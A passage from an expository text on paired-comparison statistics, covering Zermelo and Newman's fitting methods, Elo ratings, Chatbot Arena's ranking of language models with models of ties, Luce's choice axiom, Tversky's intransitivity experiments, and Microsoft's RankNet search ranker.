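Even with two players, Newman's formula can fail to converge if both strengths are updated at once. If A beat B in three games out of four, the formula sets A's strength to three times B's and B's to one third of A's. When both start at 1 and A is updated first, A becomes 3, B stays at 1, and the ratio of 3 is correct. When both are updated together, A becomes 3 and B becomes 1/3, so the ratio is 9. The next update returns both to 1, and the calculation alternates between these two states forever.

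Han and colleagues prove that Newman's formula is the fastest of a family only in a special case, where the items fall into two groups and every comparison is between the groups. For small problems the choice hardly matters, since the model is a logistic regression that standard software fits quickly. Newman notes that Newton's method, the usual way to fit it, becomes impractical with many items because the work in each step grows with the cube of the number of items.

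### When a player never loses

If D had won all nine of its games, the equation would require an expected total of 9. Any finite strength gives D some chance of losing each game, so the expected total stays below 9. The likelihood keeps rising as D's strength grows and never reaches a maximum. The denominator in Newman's formula contains D's losses, which are now zero, so D's strength becomes infinite in one step. A team that loses every game gets a strength of zero.

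Ford stated the general condition for finite scores. However the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Fang and colleagues confirm that, once the zero is fixed, the scores exist and are unique exactly when this condition holds. It is stricter than the chain of comparisons that Shah and colleagues required, because it also requires wins in both directions. It can fail even if every item has lost at least once. If one division of a league wins all its matches against another, the distance between the divisions is infinite, even though each has its own winners and losers.

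Zermelo had already dealt with such cases, and in more detail than Ford. He divided the tournament into the smallest groups that could be rated on their own, fitted each group separately, and placed the groups in order, with infinite distances between them. The results do not always determine this order. For example, two groups may never have played each other and may both have lost to everyone else.

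Researchers often remove items that have only wins or only losses before fitting the model. Newman, for example, left three of 66 vervet monkeys out of a study of dominance. Removing such items often excludes the very best and the very worst.

Another remedy, described by Newman, is to give every player two fictitious games against an average player, one won and one lost. This is equivalent to assuming, before any games, that a player's chance of beating the average player is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A newcomer who wins five games out of five against average players then has six wins and one loss, and gets a strength of 6 instead of infinity. The fictitious games heavily affect the rating of a player with few real games, but their influence fades as results accumulate.

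### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that needs only simple arithmetic to rate a chess federation's thousands of players as their abilities change and new results keep arriving. Glickman reports that American chess adopted it in the early 1960s and the World Chess Federation in the early 1970s.

In the logistic form of the system, a player with rating R who faces an opponent with rating R′ has the expected score

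E = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R − R′)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry probability on a different scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. After the game, the player's new rating is

R + K(S − E)

where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single game can move a rating.

If a player rated 1500 plays one rated 1700, the lower-rated player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24. With K = 32, a win adds 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to that player's rating, and the opponent loses the same number. A draw adds about 8 points, and a loss subtracts about 8.

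The update is one step of gradient descent on the pairwise logistic loss, where S − E is the push described earlier and K is the step size in rating points. Zermelo's method reduces the same loss, but it goes through all the games repeatedly until the strengths stop changing, while Elo's system uses each game only once.

An Elo rating therefore depends on the order of the games. Suppose two players start at 1500, play each other twice and win one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1516 and becomes the favourite, so that player drops 17.5 points by losing the second and ends about three points behind. A maximum-likelihood fit would rate the two as equal. This order dependence can be an advantage when rating people, since recent games reflect current ability better than old ones. An unbeaten player's rating also stays finite after any number of games. It rises with every win,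 but by less and less if the opponents stay the same.

Glickman calls tournament players "indirect inheritors" of Zermelo's work. He also notes that Elo did not cite Zermelo, so the connection is in the formula, and Elo may well have developed his system without knowing the paper.

### Ranking chatbots by public votes

Chatbot Arena is in effect a very large, uneven tournament between language models. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, report that it collected over two million votes on more than 150 models in its first year. The ranking method that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024 fits all the votes together by maximum likelihood, which makes it closer to Zermelo's method than to Elo, although Ameli and colleagues, like many people, describe the ranking as an Elo system. Fitting the votes together suits language models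 better than a running update does, because a fixed version of a model does not change between votes, so their order should not affect its score.

Visitors can also declare a tie, an outcome that the Bradley–Terry model does not include. Chiang and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, which Newman says is also the practice in Elo ratings. Zermelo had suggested in a footnote doubling all wins and losses and counting each draw as one win and one loss. Both methods give the same strengths, but Glickman warns that the doubled data make the estimates look more precise than they are.

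Counting a tie as half a win for each side produces reasonable scores but loses information. Two chatbots that tie 100 times get the same scores as two that win 50 times each. In the first case visitors may see no difference between the answers, while in the second they have clear preferences that happen to balance. The model also cannot predict how often ties will occur.

Two older extensions give ties a probability of their own. In the one that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967, a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference between two items falls below a threshold. In 1970 Roger Davidson instead added a third term to the bottom of the fraction. In Newman's notation,

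P(i beats j) = p_i/(p_i + p_j + 2ν√(p_i p_j))

P(tie) = 2ν√(p_i p_j)/(p_i + p_j + 2ν√(p_i p_j))

Here ν is the odds of a tie between equally strong players. If ν is ½, equal players tie in a third of their games. With the same ν, if one player is four times as strong as the other, the stronger wins with probability 4/7, they tie with probability 2/7, and the weaker wins with probability 1/7. Ties become rarer as the difference in strength grows.

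When Ameli and colleagues fitted both models to Chatbot Arena's votes, the errors for ties exceeded 10%, because each model used one number for the whole site and some pairs tie more often than others. They therefore let the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair, calculating it from a few numbers for each chatbot instead of fitting a separate one for every pair. This reduced the error for ties about a hundredfold, and they report similar gains for wins and losses. But extra parameters almost always improve the fit to the data used, and fitting ties better does not by itself show that the ranking of chatbots is more accurate.

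Ameli and colleagues also restored a part of Thurstone's law that Case V leaves out, by allowing the impressions of different chatbots to have different spreads and to be correlated. Many sets of correlations predict the same outcomes, so the votes cannot determine the correlations uniquely, but they do determine a measure of how dissimilar two chatbots are. The researchers used this measure to group the chatbots.

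A chatbot's rank is often less certain than its score. A lead of 5 points on Elo's scale means winning 50.7% of the votes that are not ties. Distinguishing this from an even split with 95% confidence would take more than 18,000 direct votes between the two chatbots. Indirect comparisons through other chatbots reduce that number, but only if a single score per chatbot describes all the pairs well. Fang and colleagues describe uncertainty about ranks as a harder statistical problem than uncertainty about scores. The votes could also contain cycles, which scores cannot represent, for instance if one chatbot is better at code and another at conversation.

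Better statistics cannot correct for results that companies choose not to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest and the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right.

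## Luce's choice axiom and the experiments that tested it

The formula of Zermelo, Bradley and Terry applies to two competitors at a time. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist Duncan Luce considered choices from menus of any size. He derived the formula for pairs from one assumption about how a person's choices from a large menu relate to their choices from a smaller one.

Suppose a customer visits a café every day and takes coffee on 50% of days, tea on 30% and milk on 20%. If the café runs out of milk, Luce's choice axiom predicts coffee with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% and tea with probability 37.5%. Milk's share goes to the other drinks in proportion to the shares they already had. In symbols, if T is the full menu and S is a part of it that contains i,

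P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σ_(k in S) P_T(k)

Multiplying both sides by the sum gives P_T(i) as a product of two probabilities, one for narrowing the menu down to S and one for choosing i from S. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Luce thought that people make many choices in such stages. He accepted that how a person groups the options probably affects complex choices, but argued that it should not affect simple ones.

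### A ratio scale, pairs and rankings

The axiom leads directly to a strength for each option. Let w_i = c × P_T(i), where c is any positive number. The constant cancels, and the axiom becomes

P_S(i) = w_i / Σ_(k in S) w_k

With c = 10, coffee has strength 5, tea 3 and milk 2. Any other strengths that give the same probabilities are these numbers multiplied by a constant. Strength is therefore measured on a ratio scale, like weight. Coffee is 2.5 times as strong as milk whatever the value of c, but its strength is 5 only because we chose c = 10. Multiplying the strengths by a constant adds a constant to the scores, which are their logarithms, so the zero of the scores is arbitrary, as described earlier.

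For a menu of two, the formula is w_i/(w_i + w_j), which is the Bradley–Terry model. For larger menus, economists call it the multinomial logit model (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*). The usual form of the theory assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen. If the customer never took milk or water when coffee was available, both would have strength zero, and the formula would give 0/0 for a choice between them.

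The axiom also gives a model of rankings if a person builds a ranking by choosing the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model, named after Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett. The customer ranks coffee first with probability 5/10 and then tea above milk with probability 3/5, so the order coffee, tea, milk has probability 0.30. The model agrees with the one for pairs. The three rankings that put coffee above tea have probabilities 0.30, 0.20 and 0.125, which add up to 0.625, the probability that the customer chooses coffee over tea when only those two are available.

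However, the probabilities of the rankings can depend on whether people start with the best item or the worst. Suppose the customer crosses off the worst drink first, and these rejections also follow the axiom. The strengths for rejection must then be 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2 to agree with the choices between pairs, so milk comes last with probability 48%, compared with 51% when the customer picks the best drink first. The gap is small here, but it means that the axiom cannot in general hold for both choosing and rejecting.

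### Near-copies

For any menu that contains both i and j, dividing P_S(i) by P_S(j) cancels the sum and leaves w_i/w_j. The odds of choosing i over j are therefore the same whatever else is on the menu, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the café, the odds of coffee over tea are 5 to 3 whether or not the menu includes milk.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 why the axiom is too strong. In a well-known version of his objection, a traveller takes a train and a red bus equally often. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour, which the traveller does not care about. One would expect the traveller to keep taking the train half the time and to split the other half between the two buses.

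| Menu | Train | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| All three, if the buses split their share | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| All three, under Luce's axiom | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Under the axiom, the odds of choosing the train over the red bus must stay at 1 to 1, so the new bus is predicted to take as much share from the train as from the red bus. With nine identical buses, the train's predicted share falls to 10%.

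Pairwise comparisons do not reveal this failure, because the traveller is indifferent within every pair and three equal strengths fit that pattern perfectly. The error appears only when someone uses the strengths to predict a choice among all three options.

One remedy is to apply the axiom in stages, first to the choice between bus and train and then to the colour of the bus, which gives the train 50% and each bus 25%. But the result then depends on how the options are grouped, as Luce had accepted it would in complex choices, and someone has to decide on the grouping.

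### Back to Thurstone through Gumbel noise

Luce's axiom doesn't mention impressions, but Thurstone's theory leads to the same formula if the noise has a particular shape. Let the impression of option i be s_i plus a random number g, drawn separately for each option from the Gumbel distribution:

P(g ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x))

This is also called the double exponential or extreme-value distribution. Its right tail is longer than its left, and it arises as a limit for the largest of many random draws.

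To find the chance that option i makes the largest impression, replace each impression u with t = e^(−u), so that the largest impression has the smallest t. For option i, the probability that t exceeds a given value is then

P(t_i > t) = exp(−w_i t), where w_i = e^(s_i)

This is the distribution of the waiting time for an event that occurs at a steady rate w_i, so the option with the largest impression is the one whose event happens first. In any short interval, each event's chance of occurring is proportional to its rate, so i comes first with probability w_i / Σ w_k. With two options, this is w_i/(w_i + w_j) = σ(s_i − s_j). The same calculation applies to the race to one point described earlier, in which two sides score at random moments.

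Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley and asks whether noise other than the Gumbel would also work. Some odd distributions do work for pairs, because they also produce logistic differences, but only Gumbel noise reproduces Luce's axiom for choices among three options.

Yellott also gives a simpler reason for choosing the Gumbel distribution. Suppose a person chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among Thurstone models with independent impressions, only the one with Gumbel noise guarantees this for every k. Thurstone had allowed that another curve might fit better than the normal, but the Gumbel distribution was practically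 unknown in 1927.

Someone who chose by Luce's two stages would produce the same shares as someone whose mind contained scores with Gumbel noise, so the derivation does not show that people have such scores. Pairwise comparisons are even less informative, because they do not determine the noise distribution even if people do form noisy impressions. A good fit of the Bradley–Terry model is therefore evidence about the pattern of choices but little evidence about what causes it.

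The derivation helps explain why the axiom fails for the buses. It draws an independent impression for each bus, which gives the buses two chances to beat the train. But a traveller who can tell the buses apart only by colour should have nearly the same impression of both, so the mistake is to assume independence. Thurstone's Case V makes the same assumption and also gives each vehicle a third of the trips. His full law allows correlated impressions, and with a correlation close to 1 between the two buses, the train keeps about half the trips.

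### What the model requires of three items

When the data consist only of pairs, nobody observes a larger menu, and independence of irrelevant alternatives cannot be tested directly. The Bradley–Terry model still imposes a condition on every three items. As in the example of the four teams, the odds must multiply along a chain:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

Under Luce's choice axiom, if A beats B with odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, then A beats C with odds of 6 to 1. Luce called this the product rule. Equivalently, the two possible cycles, A over B over C over A and its reverse, are equally likely in one round of independent comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues show that the rule is also sufficient, meaning that if the odds multiply this way for every three items, some set of scores reproduces every probability under the logistic link.

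Two other, less demanding conditions apply when A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that A beat C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C.

| Condition | If A beats B 66.7% of the time and B beats C 75%, then A beats C |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | exactly 85.7% |
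| Thurstone's Case V | exactly 86.5% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 75% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |

Every model with one score per item and a rising link function satisfies the strong condition, because if A scores above B and B scores above C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps. Data that violate the product rule count against the logistic link but might still fit another link, while data that violate the strong condition rule out all of these models.

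Near-copies can violate the strong condition even in paired comparisons, if one copy is slightly better or worse than the other. In the earlier example, 99% of people call a theft of $101 more serious than a theft of $100. Suppose half of people consider the $100 theft more serious than a certain forgery. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires at least 99% to consider the $101 theft more serious than the forgery, although an extra dollar should hardly change anyone's mind. Thurstone's full law doesn't require this, and predicts about 59% if the two thefts have the correlation of 0.99 assumed earlier, all dispersions are equal, and neither theft is correlated with the forgery.

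Such cases violate the strong condition but not the weak one, since the $101 theft still beats the forgery more than half the time. Violations of the weak condition are more serious, because the majority choices then form a cycle and no ranking agrees with all of them.

### Tversky's gambles

Several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) thought that cycles would be hard to find without a theory of where to look. He suspected that people often compare options one feature at a time and ignore small differences. An employer might hire the more intelligent candidate if the gap in test scores is large, but go by experience if it is small. Small gaps between successive candidates can add up to a large gap between the first and the last, and the preference then reverses.

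He designed five gambles on this principle:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so people could easily compare the prizes of neighbouring gambles but not the chances. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the two were neighbours, and the one with the better chance when they were far apart.

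Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the two gambles in every pair 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles to keep them from remembering their earlier answers, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

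Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and the violations were significant for five of them under Tversky's test. One student chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e at least 75% of the time, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another student said in an interview that he chose the higher payoff when the difference between gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. When asked, he said he did not think this could lead to intransitive choices, but he was not sure.

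Tversky's selection of subjects does not undermine his claim that reliable cycles can be produced in some people, but it means that six out of eight is not an estimate of how common cycles are. He also chose the gambles carefully. When he gave 36 other students a single session with three sets of gambles, 13 met his screening criterion on the original set, but only 6 did when he doubled the differences in probability, and 8 when he reduced the differences in prizes.

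In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky screened 36 students, kept 15 and adjusted the profiles for each student according to how large a difference the student seemed to ignore. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% expected under weak stochastic transitivity. The students made only three choices for each pair, fewer than in the experiment with gambles.

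Tversky also proved that people who compare options feature by feature are guaranteed to have transitive preferences only under narrow conditions. Suppose a person takes the difference between two options on each feature, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. With three or more features, transitivity is guaranteed only if every advantage or disadvantage is proportional to the difference, in which case the person could equally well have given each option a score. If someone gives small differences less than proportional weight, some sets of options will produce a cycle.

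### Cycles or changes of mind

The standard distribution for Tversky's test doesn't apply to weak stochastic transitivity, because that hypothesis sets limits on probabilities instead of fixing their values. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected the error in 1985 and found only one of the violations significant. Few researchers noticed the correction, which received fewer than 25 citations in the 20 years before 2011, while Tversky's paper received over 600. In 2005, a Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson again favoured Tversky's conclusions among the models it compared.

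Regenwetter and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if the violations were significant. A person whose ranking is consistent on each occasion can still produce a cycle overall if the ranking changes between occasions. They imagine an academic adviser who always picks the nearest of three meeting places, but who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. Over the week, she can choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Pooling answers from people who are each consistent but rank the options differently can also produce a cycle.

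In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) attribute the controversy to a related weakness in Tversky's analysis, which did not allow participants to have different true orders of preference.

Changing rankings cannot produce every pattern. If someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, both preferences must hold together on at least 80%, and on all of those the person also prefers A to C. In general,

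P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

For up to five options, these limits, one for each ordered triple, are all that a mixture of rankings without ties requires.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six fell outside the limits, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01). Another had a p-value of 0.05. The student described above chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so a mixture of rankings would require choosing a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times out of 20. The student did so three times (15%), and chance could explain the difference.

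They then repeated the experiment with 18 students in Illinois, without screening anyone and with prizes raised to modern values. They added two sets of gambles, one with equal average winnings and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student again made 20 choices per pair. Only two of the 54 sets of answers violated the limits significantly, about as many as chance would produce, and both came from the same student.

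This is good evidence that most people do not make strongly cyclic choices between such gambles, but weaker evidence that nobody does. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect a violation 77% of the time, but this is the average for patterns drawn at random from all those the limits exclude. The test could have less power against the mild cycles that Tversky's theory predicts. The researchers also accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data.

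Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) saw no consensus that any situation produces systematic violations of transitivity, because true cycles are hard to separate from random errors. *Risky decision making* (2016) also calls the earlier evidence indecisive, since transitive models could explain it too.

### How well one score per option describes a person

The Bradley–Terry model could still fail even if each of Tversky's students had a consistent ranking at every moment, because it assumes that the scores stay fixed and only the noise varies. Tversky published every student's choices, so we can fit the model to the choices of two students, the one with the cycle described above and one of the two whose choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity.

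| Pair | Student with a cycle: observed | Bradley–Terry fit | Student without a cycle: observed | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 75% | 48% | 60% | 56% |
| b over c | 85% | 56% | 65% | 63% |
| c over d | 80% | 48% | 60% | 66% |
| d over e | 85% | 49% | 40% | 55% |
| a over e | 15% | 51% | 85% | 84% |

The model fits the student without a cycle well, but not the student with one. Over all ten pairs, the chi-square statistic for the fit is about 4 for the first student and about 48 for the second. If the model were correct, the statistic would exceed 12.6 only one time in 20. The student with the cycle chose the five gambles 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 times, each out of the 80 times it was offered. The fitted scores depend only on these totals, so they are nearly equal, and the model describes someone with strong and mostly predictable preferences as almost indifferent.

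The Bradley–Terry model therefore fits some individuals and not others, regardless of how the dispute over transitivity is resolved. The misfit for the student with the cycle is far too large to be chance, whether the student compared options feature by feature or had a ranking that changed. But Tversky selected this student for a tendency to choose in this way, so the case shows that the model can fail badly but doesn't show that it usually does.

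The model is easier to defend as an approximation. Most of the evidence for cycles comes from options designed to produce them, in which one feature gets slightly worse at each step while another gets slightly better. Where options differ in many unrelated ways, a single score per option may predict most choices reasonably well. The errors are also partly predictable, and should be largest when some options are near-copies of one another or when people trade one feature against another and ignore small differences. An analyst can check for both by comparing the observed and fitted shares for each pair, if each pair has enough comparisons.

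Transitivity can also be defended as a rule that people ought to follow. If someone prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, a trader could charge a small sum for each exchange and return the person to x with less money. Most of Tversky's students said that people should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices had not been. But Tversky doubted that their behaviour was irrational, because ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a good choice, unless someone designs the options to exploit this habit, as Tversky did in his experiment.

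Luce came to regard his axiom, too, as a standard of rational choice, but the argument about the trader shows only that settled preferences should not form a cycle. It does not show that odds should multiply along a chain, or that a new option should reduce the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion. A traveller who takes the train half the time, whether there is one colour of bus or two, violates Luce's axiom but is no worse off.

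## RankNet: ordering web search results, 2005

Thurstone's offences, Zermelo's chess players and Tversky's gambles were few enough for each to have its own score. RankNet, a search ranking program from Microsoft, instead computes each page's score from the page's features. It learns to compute these scores from pairs of pages.

Burges and colleagues worked with 17,004 queries from the US market of a commercial search engine. A simpler program had already selected up to 1,000 pages for each query, and RankNet ordered them using 569 features for each page. Most of the features measure how well the query matches the page's title, address and text, or the text of links that lead to the page, so the same page has different feature values, and a different score, for each query. Other features describe the page regardless of the query.

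Other researchers had already trained ranking programs on pairs. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims inferred the pairs from clicks. If a user clicks the third result but skips the second, the third probably suits that user better. His ranking support vector machine scores a page by a weighted sum of its features and is trained to score the better page at least 1 point higher. In *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences* (2003), Freund, Iyer and colleagues presented RankBoost, which adds up many crude rankings, weighted so that the total misorders few pairs. Unlike RankNet, neither method gives a probability that one page is better than another.

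### Scoring pages that nobody has compared

The simplest version of RankNet also scores a page by a weighted sum of its features. A larger version puts ten hidden units between the features and the score. Each unit computes its own weighted sum and passes it through a nonlinear function, and the network combines the ten results into a score. This version uses the same 5,700 or so adjustable numbers to score all 384,314 pages in the training data.

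Suppose pages have only two features, the number of query words in the title and the number in the address. Page A has 3 and 1, page B has 1 and 2, and A is the better page. If both weights start at zero, the scores are equal, so the model gives A a probability of 0.5 of being better, and the push is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Each weight then changes by the push, times the difference between the two pages on that feature, times a step size. With a step size of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 0.1, and the second falls by 0.05. A now scores 0.25 and B scores 0. A third page with features 4 and 1, which appeared in no comparison, scores 0.35 and ranks first.

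The third page's place depends entirely on the assumption that whatever made A better than B also makes other pages better. One pair is poor evidence for that, but millions of pairs from thousands of queries are much better, because a feature that favors the better page in some queries and the worse page in others gets little weight.

A network could also take two pages as input and predict which is better. Ordering 1,000 pages might then require 499,500 runs per query instead of 1,000, and the answers could form cycles. Burges and colleagues rejected this design as too slow for many applications.

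### The cost function and its gradient

Let d be the score gap s_i − s_j, and let t be the target, the probability with which page i should rank above page j. RankNet's cost for the pair is

C = −t log σ(d) − (1 − t) log(1 − σ(d))

which simplifies to

C = −td + log(1 + e^d)

When t is 1, this is the pairwise logistic loss, −log σ(d). When t is ½, the loss is lowest when d is zero, so RankNet can also learn from pairs that should tie. In a trial on artificial data, adding ties changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

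The slope of the cost with respect to the gap is σ(d) − t, the predicted probability minus the target. For any weight w in the network, the slope is

∂C/∂w = (σ(d) − t)(∂s_i/∂w − ∂s_j/∂w)

To calculate the gradient, the program runs the network on the first page and stores the output and slope of every unit, then runs it with the same weights on the second page. The factor σ(d) − t depends on both scores, so the program can calculate it only after both runs. The program multiplies this factor by the difference between the two pages' slopes and adjusts every weight accordingly. Pairs are needed only to calculate the cost during training, and the trained network scores one page at a time.

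### Why 0.6 and 0.6 make 0.69

Because each page has a single score, the probabilities for different pairs are not independent of one another. If P_AB is the probability that A should rank above B, then

P_AC = P_AB P_BC / (1 + 2P_AB P_BC − P_AB − P_BC)

If A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.6, the model has to give A a probability of 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 of beating C. This is Luce's product rule again. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 1.5 × 1.5 gives odds of 2.25 to 1. After ten such steps the probability reaches 0.98.

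Burges and colleagues prove that the probabilities between neighbours in a chain can take any values and that they determine all the others. They find it appealing that confidence builds up along the chain. This is reasonable if the pages differ mainly in one respect. But if A beats B because it is more detailed, and B beats C because it is more recent, there is no reason to expect A to beat C with exactly the 0.69 probability that the rule gives. The web experiment could not test the rule because the researchers had no measured probabilities. For every pair, they set the target probability that the page with the higher grade ranks above the other to 1.

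### The objection to Bradley and Terry

RankNet uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but Burges and colleagues cite Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper to distinguish their model from it. They describe the earlier model as assuming that every item has an underlying probability p, which serves as its strength, and call this assumption "overly restrictive for our needs". Their example is a ranking in which A is certain to beat B, B is certain to beat C, and A is certain to beat C. No set of p's can reproduce this ranking, because A is certain to beat B only if B's strength is zero, and then B can't be certain to beat C.

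RankNet can't reproduce this ranking either. The logistic function stays below 1 for every finite gap, so no finite scores make A certain to beat B. Burges and colleagues note that p_i could be set proportional to e^(s_i), which makes the two formulas identical. Both can get arbitrarily close to certainty. For example, strengths of 10,000, 100 and 1, which correspond to scores of 9.2, 4.6 and 0, give probabilities of 0.990 for A over B and for B over C, and 0.9999 for A over C.

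A more charitable reading is that the researchers didn't want to assume that true probabilities underlie the grades. RankNet can be trained on contradictory or extreme targets, and training searches for the scores that fit them best. But fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood also finds the best-fitting scores when results are contradictory, as Zermelo's chess tournaments showed, so the objection doesn't distinguish the two models.

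The RankNet paper cites a 1988 paper on neural networks by Baum and Wilczek for the logistic function, which Burges later called "a known device in neural network training". Burges and his colleagues knew the Bradley–Terry model, but they seem to have arrived at the formula through neural networks rather than the statistics of paired comparisons.

### Targets of 0 and 1

With a target of 0.9, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.2, where the model also predicts 0.9. With a target of 1, the loss has no minimum. It falls from 0.049 at a gap of 3 to 0.002 at a gap of 6, and keeps falling slightly as the gap widens further.

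This is the problem of the unbeaten chess player, and grades make it unavoidable if every page has a free score. A query's highest-graded pages never lose to a page with a lower grade, so Ford's condition for finite scores fails for every query whose pages have different grades. Joachims's method avoids this difficulty because a pair adds nothing to the loss once the better page is 1 point ahead. The *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* gives the losses as max(0, 1 − d) for the ranking support vector machine and log(1 + e^(−d)) for RankNet, where d is the better page's score minus the other page's score.

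In practice, RankNet's scores stay finite because one network has to serve all the queries and gets some pairs wrong. Doubling every weight in the linear version doubles the score gap between the pages in each pair. This lowers the loss on correctly ordered pairs but raises it on the others, from 3.0 to 6.0 if the worse page was 3 points ahead. The two effects balance at some finite gap size. If the network can order every training pair correctly, as RankNet did with 1,000 artificial pages, the gaps can keep growing until training stops. This matters little for search but more for reward models.

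### From grades to 3,464,289 pairs

Judges had graded one or more pages for each query from 1 (a poor match) to 5 (an excellent one). The researchers used two thirds of the queries, 11,336, for training, and paired any two pages that had different grades for the same query. For example, a query with two pages graded 5, three graded 3 and five graded 1 gives 2 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 5 = 31 of the 45 possible pairs. The training queries gave 3,464,289 pairs, or about 306 per query.

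Nobody had compared the two pages of a pair directly, so these pairs lack the advantages that Shah and colleagues measured for direct comparison. If one judge was stricter than another, that difference carried over into the pairs. The pairs also can't contain cycles, because grades are numbers, so the conversion removed any inconsistency people might have shown in choosing between pages, as some of Tversky's students did with gambles. It also discards the distance between grades, since a 5 against a 4 and a 5 against a 1 both have the target 1.

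Some of the pairs included a page nobody had graded. Judges had graded mostly pages near the top of earlier rankings, so even a page marked "poor" was sometimes quite relevant. To provide clearer examples of bad pages, the researchers added a random 2% of the ungraded pages and treated them as less relevant than any graded page, although some of the added pages were probably good.

RankNet's probabilities mean something different from Thurstone's, which described disagreement among people. If a RankNet prediction of 75% is accurate, the first page has the better grade in three out of four pairs whose features differ in the same way. The uncertainty comes largely from information the features leave out.

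### Measuring the quality of a list

The researchers measured the results by normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, which gives most weight to the first few results. For a list cut off after 15 pages, one adds up

(2^r − 1)/log(1 + j)

over the positions j from 1 to 15, where r is the grade of the page in position j. The total is then divided by the highest total that any order of the same pages could achieve, so a perfect list scores 1. An ungraded page counts as 0. A page graded 5 is worth 31 and one graded 3 is worth 7, before the division by the logarithm. Position 2 counts for 63% as much as position 1, and position 15 for 25%.

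Suppose a query has one page graded 5, one graded 3, and many ungraded pages. If the two graded pages are in the top two positions but in the wrong order, NDCG is 0.75. If the page graded 5 is first and the page graded 3 is at position 15, NDCG is 0.92. The second list has the higher NDCG even though it has 13 pairs in the wrong order and the first list has only one.

| System | NDCG at rank 15 | Training time |
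|---|---|---|
| PRank with products of features | 0.327 ± 0.011 | 39 h 52 min |
| Linear PRank | 0.412 ± 0.010 | 11 min |
| Averaged PRank | 0.454 ± 0.011 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp | 0.460 ± 0.011 | 23 min |
| RankNet, linear | 0.477 ± 0.010 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 ± 0.010 | 5 h 51 min |

These results come from 2,834 test queries not used in training, with 95% confidence intervals. PRank learns to grade individual pages. RankProp is a network that predicts a target value for each page and repeatedly adjusts the targets to match the current order.

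The two-layer net scored clearly higher than RankProp, the best rival. Its advantage over the linear net is uncertain, since their intervals overlap (0.478 to 0.498 and 0.467 to 0.487, respectively). A Wilcoxon test could reject the hypothesis that the two nets perform equally only at the 16% level, far from the usual 5%. The two-layer net did better on its training queries (0.500) than on the test queries, which suggests that more data would have improved it. The linear net scored almost the same on both and was probably at the limit of its capacity.

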